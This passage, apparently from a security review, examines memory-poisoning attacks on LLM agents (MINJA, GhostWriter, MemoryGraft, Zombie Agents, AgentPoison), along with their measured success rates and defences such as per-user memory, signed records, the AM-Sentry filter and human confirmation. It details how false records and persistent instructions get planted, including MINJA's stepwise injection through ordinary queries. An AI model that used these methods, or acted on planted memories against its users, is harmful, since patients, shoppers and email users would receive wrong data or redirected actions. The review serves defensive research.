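However, an attacker can also use indirect routes. Wang and colleagues point to workplace assistants that serve a whole chat channel from one shared memory, such as Anthropic's Claude Tag in Slack. Any member of the channel, or anyone who takes over a member's account, can influence what the agent remembers for the others. If each user has a separate memory, an attacker can put the payload in a web page, document or email and wait for the victim's agent to read it.

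Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested the email route with an attack called GhostWriter. They sent emails and calendar invitations to five agents with different memory systems, each run on four language models. One payload was a false notice that a colleague's email address had changed. About 98% of the payloads ended up in memory, and on average a planted memory changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time. The injection rate was below 100% only on Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform text before storing it. The agents started with only five simulated working days of memory, so the planted records had few genuine ones to compete with.

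### MINJA: writing through ordinary queries

The attack by Dong and colleagues, MINJA, requires only an ordinary user account on an agent that stores completed tasks in a memory shared by all users. In one version, the attacker chooses two patients and wants later questions about the first to return the second patient's data, such as the wrong prescription. The attacker can't write the false record, so the agent has to produce it:

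1. The attacker asks a normal question about the first patient and adds a claim that this patient's data has moved to the second patient's file.
2. The agent accepts the claim, begins its reasoning with it and looks in the wrong file. It then stores the question and the reasoning together.
3. The attacker asks again with less of the added text each time. The agent retrieves its own earlier reasoning as an example and repeats the false step, until the stored question looks normal.

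MINJA uses no gradients. The patient's number acts as the trigger, and the victim's own doctor will type it.

| Agent | Data | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records | eICU | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Shopping | Webshop | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Shopping | Webshop | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering | MMLU | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
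| Question answering | MMLU | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

Injection success is the share of the attacker's queries for which the agent produced the false reasoning. Attack success is the share of later queries about the victim for which the agent's response contained that reasoning. Others often cite MINJA for injection success above 95% and attack success above 70%. Injection success was above 95% in all six settings. Attack success averaged 76.8% but was above 70% in only three settings.

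These tests favoured the attacker. The health-record and question-answering agents stored every run, with no selection step that could have excluded poisoned records. For each pair of patients, the health-record agent started with four records in memory and received 15 attack queries and 50 ordinary ones. Even if each attack query left only one poisoned record, about 22% of the memory would be poisoned, compared with less than 0.1% for AgentPoison's driving agent. The ordinary queries also never mentioned the victim, so the memory gained no genuine records about that patient.

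When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on eICU, and it barely changed for the shopping agent. They suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar across patients, which makes the retriever less likely to pick the poisoned ones.

### The same attack on a memory with genuine records

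*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026) tested MINJA on a health-record agent that already had some correct records. The test used one pair of patients, one test question and 50 wordings of the attack. The agent retrieved records by edit distance, as the original EHRAgent does. The table shows attack success.

| Genuine records at the start | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
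|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six genuine records nearly stopped the attack when the agent retrieved three records. Only two of the six concerned the victim, and those two probably accounted for most of this effect because their questions resembled the test question. Increasing the number of attack queries from two to four made little difference.

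When the agent retrieved more records, poisoned ones appeared in the prompt again. In the last row, the attacker sent four queries, so if the memory was reset before each test, it held ten records and the agent retrieved all of them. Yet the attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded less often than with an empty memory. Genuine records therefore seem to help both by displacing poisoned ones and by giving the model better examples to imitate.

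The exact rates are uncertain. The unrounded figure for GPT-4o-mini with six records is 6.67%, which matches 1 in 15 or 2 in 30 but no count out of 50, so some tests may have been smaller than described. Sunil and colleagues expect attacks on real hospital systems, with millions of records, to be much harder, but that depends on which records the system holds. A new patient has no earlier records to compete with the poisoned ones, and a million records about other people may not make the attack harder.

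### A retriever close enough to the victim's

An attacker who computes a trigger needs a surrogate that resembles the victim's retriever. Wang and colleagues argue that this is realistic because many applications use public embedding models, and their triggers transferred between most of the models they tested. But a good surrogate doesn't help against agents that don't retrieve by embedding, such as the original EHRAgent and Hermes.

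Attacks in plain language depend less on the surrogate. MINJA performed about equally well with six embedding models, because its stored questions resemble future ones under each of them. In GhostWriter, the attacker used a different embedding model from the agents. It grouped a public collection of emails by topic, then rewrote the planted message until its average similarity to the relevant group was high enough. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agents retrieved the planted memory in 79% to 100% of tests.

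### Who puts the trigger into the query?

For computed triggers, this is probably the hardest condition to meet. Wang and colleagues suggest three ways of meeting it.

The attacker could type the trigger themselves. On a shared agent, this makes sense if the agent is allowed to do things the attacker isn't, such as deleting a patient's data. But an agent that deletes the data for the attacker because of a stored example might also do so when asked directly. The backdoor would then add little, except perhaps a way past filters that look for harmful requests.

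The victim could type the trigger without knowing it. An attacker might fit the trigger to the victim's usual wording, but few people regularly write the kind of phrase that a gradient search produces. Restricting the search to familiar phrases would leave fewer candidates and make the backdoor harder to hide.

The trigger could also be in content that the agent reads. The attacker puts the phrase in a web page or email, and it enters the agent's context when the user asks for a summary. A filter that searches this content for hostile instructions would find none, because the payload is already in the agent's memory. This is the best case for a computed trigger, but it works only if the agent searches its memory using the text of the page or email. If the agent embeds only the user's question, the phrase never reaches the retriever. The attacker also needs a reason not to put the whole payload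 in the page or email, which would be simpler.

A trigger is especially hard to insert into the driving agent's queries because software writes them from sensor data. An attacker would have to alter that software, in which case they would have easier ways to stop the car, or get the perception system to copy a six-token phrase from the road into its description.

### Whether the agent acts

Retrieved records strongly influence agents. Lin and colleagues describe an attack, MCFA, in which a retrieved memory overrode the user's explicit instructions and determined which tools the agent called, in what order and with what arguments. But retrieval doesn't guarantee harm. AgentPoison's health-record agent planned many deletions that it never carried out. Results also differ widely between models and between the programs that run them, as the tests on Hermes and OpenClaw showed.

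### Attacks that need no optimised trigger

Some attacks need no trigger. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) plants records of supposedly successful work in an agent's memory. These records recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation, and the agent retrieves them whenever it gets a similar task. In a test on a data-analysis agent, 10 of the 110 records in memory were poisoned. Across 12 ordinary queries, those 10 accounted for 23 of the 48 retrievals (47.9%). The agent took the top three records from each of two searches, one by keyword and one by embedding, so a poisoned record had to reach the top three in only one.

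This measures retrieval, not harm. Srivastava and He wrote both the poisoned records and the 12 queries, which may have made the match closer than it would be in practice. Their attack also assumes that the agent runs code it finds in documentation, and that this code builds the poisoned memory. An attacker who can get an agent to run arbitrary code could do serious damage without changing its memory.

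In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used web pages to plant instructions that persist in an agent's memory. If the agent remembers only recent events, the attacker plants an instruction to revisit the attacker's page at every step, which renews the instruction before it expires. If the agent retrieves records by similarity, the attacker surrounds the instruction with sentences on many common subjects, so that the record is similar to a wide range of queries.

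The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when agents stored their raw history, about 12% when they stored reflections on their experience, and between 3% and 15% when they stored refined lessons. The test with similarity search also needed 300 rounds of exposure to the attacker's content, which left about 240 copies in a memory of 3,000 entries. Torres and colleagues point out that removing duplicates would prevent this build-up.

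| Attack | How the record gets in | What the later query must contain |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Direct access to the memory | A computed phrase |
| MINJA | Ordinary queries to a shared memory | The victim's number, or a chosen product or term |
| GhostWriter | An email or calendar invitation | A request on the expected topic |
| MemoryGraft | A document whose code the agent runs | A similar task |
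| Zombie Agents | A web page | Nothing in particular |

Only AgentPoison requires someone to insert an unusual phrase into a query. This lets the attacker choose when the backdoor activates and apply it to any task. Attackers using the other methods have to wait for a suitable request or affect many users at once.

### Memory poisoning outside the laboratory

Microsoft (2026) described attempts to poison the memories of assistants that people use every day. Its security researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. The links often sat behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

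All the prompts came from real businesses promoting themselves. Free tools for making such buttons are available online. The method needs no gradients, surrogate or trigger. It doesn't need a shared memory either, because the user's own click submits the instruction.

Microsoft's figures count companies' attempts to influence assistants' memories, but do not measure how often those attempts succeed. Microsoft reports that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

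None of the cases Microsoft describes involves a gradient-optimised trigger, and none of the studies of memory attacks discussed above reports a confirmed use of one outside an experiment. However, existing searches might miss such a trigger. Microsoft advises security teams to look for links containing words such as "remember" and "trusted source", which would find promotional prompts but not an optimised phrase. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists memory corruption by a hostile document among three "production incidents", but gives no date, victim or system for it.

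Attackers also have little reason to use gradients while plain text works. A computed trigger would be most useful to someone who wants a particular action at a chosen moment and expects the owner to test the agent for faults. Such an attack would be rare and hard to notice, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one.

### Limiting who can write

Some defences work without recognising a trigger. They control who may write to the memory, record where each entry came from, or restrict what the agent may do. They therefore apply equally to triggers made of gibberish or invented names and to attacks with no trigger.

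Giving each user a separate memory would have blocked MINJA as Dong and colleagues tested it, because the attacker's records would never have reached the victim. They argue that an attacker could hijack the victim's account instead, and that permission checks are unlikely to help because a MINJA attacker uses the same interface as other users. They tested neither claim. Hijacking an account is usually harder than opening one, so separate memories should still stop some attackers.

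Separate memories would prevent hospital staff from benefiting from one another's earlier queries, and attackers could still reach a victim's own memory through emails, web pages and prefilled links. Lin and colleagues call for authorising each write to memory and limiting retrieval to records that the current user may see. A hospital could then share records within a trusted team without opening its memory to every user.

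### Recording where entries came from

Srivastava and He propose that an agent sign each record with a private key after it completes a task successfully. For a query $q$ and the agent's reasoning $R$, the signature is

$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}\big(H(q\,\Vert\,R),\,K_{\mathrm{priv}}\big)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, which turns a text into a short fingerprint, and $\Vert$ joins two texts together. The agent later ignores any record whose signature doesn't match. This should stop AgentPoison's direct writes, because the attacker doesn't have the key. It would do less against MINJA, in which the agent produces the false record itself and may sign it. A signature proves who wrote a record, not that the record is true. Srivastava and He did not test the proposal.

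Torres and colleagues built and tested a defence, AM-Sentry, that takes a record's source into account. In its middle setting, a language model gives each candidate record scores from 0 to 1 for usefulness $u$, reliability $r$, type $t$ and origin $o$. The system stores the record if

$$0.6u+0.4r>0.4\qquad\text{and}\qquad t(1-o)<0.6$$

An instruction has $t=1$ and an untrusted email has $o=0.2$, so an instruction in that email scores 0.8 on the second test and the system rejects it. But contact details have $t=0.1$, so a false change of address from the same email scores only 0.08. If the model rates it essential ($u=1$), the system stores it even with $r=0$. Torres and colleagues use this same attack to illustrate GhostWriter. Their strictest setting adds a check for content that could redirect messages. They report that AM-Sentry greatly reduced GhostWriter's success while keeping the agents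 useful.

Knowing where records came from also helps with cleanup. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which an agent learned new skills from earlier ones, some of them harmful. Removing only the harmful skills restored little of the agent's lost performance, and removing everything derived from them as well restored more, though not all. A defender can find those derived skills only if the system records which entries each one came from.

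### Confirmation before risky actions

An agent can ask a person to approve every payment, deletion or message to a new address, whatever prompted the action. This avoids the base-rate problem that affects detectors, because nobody has to judge whether a record is poisoned. Yang and colleagues recommend a related measure, policy checks on tool calls influenced by retrieved memories, but did not test it. Few studies have measured such controls. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that carry over between sessions, although the tests by Dash and colleagues do cover them.

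Asking the user to confirm an action would probably work best when the harm is obvious on the screen. A clinician who asked for a summary would notice a request to delete the patient's data. An email to a colleague's supposed new address is easier to approve by mistake, and people who see too many requests may stop reading them. A driving agent has no time to ask before it brakes. When the harm is a false answer, such as a bad medical recommendation, there may be no separate action to approve.
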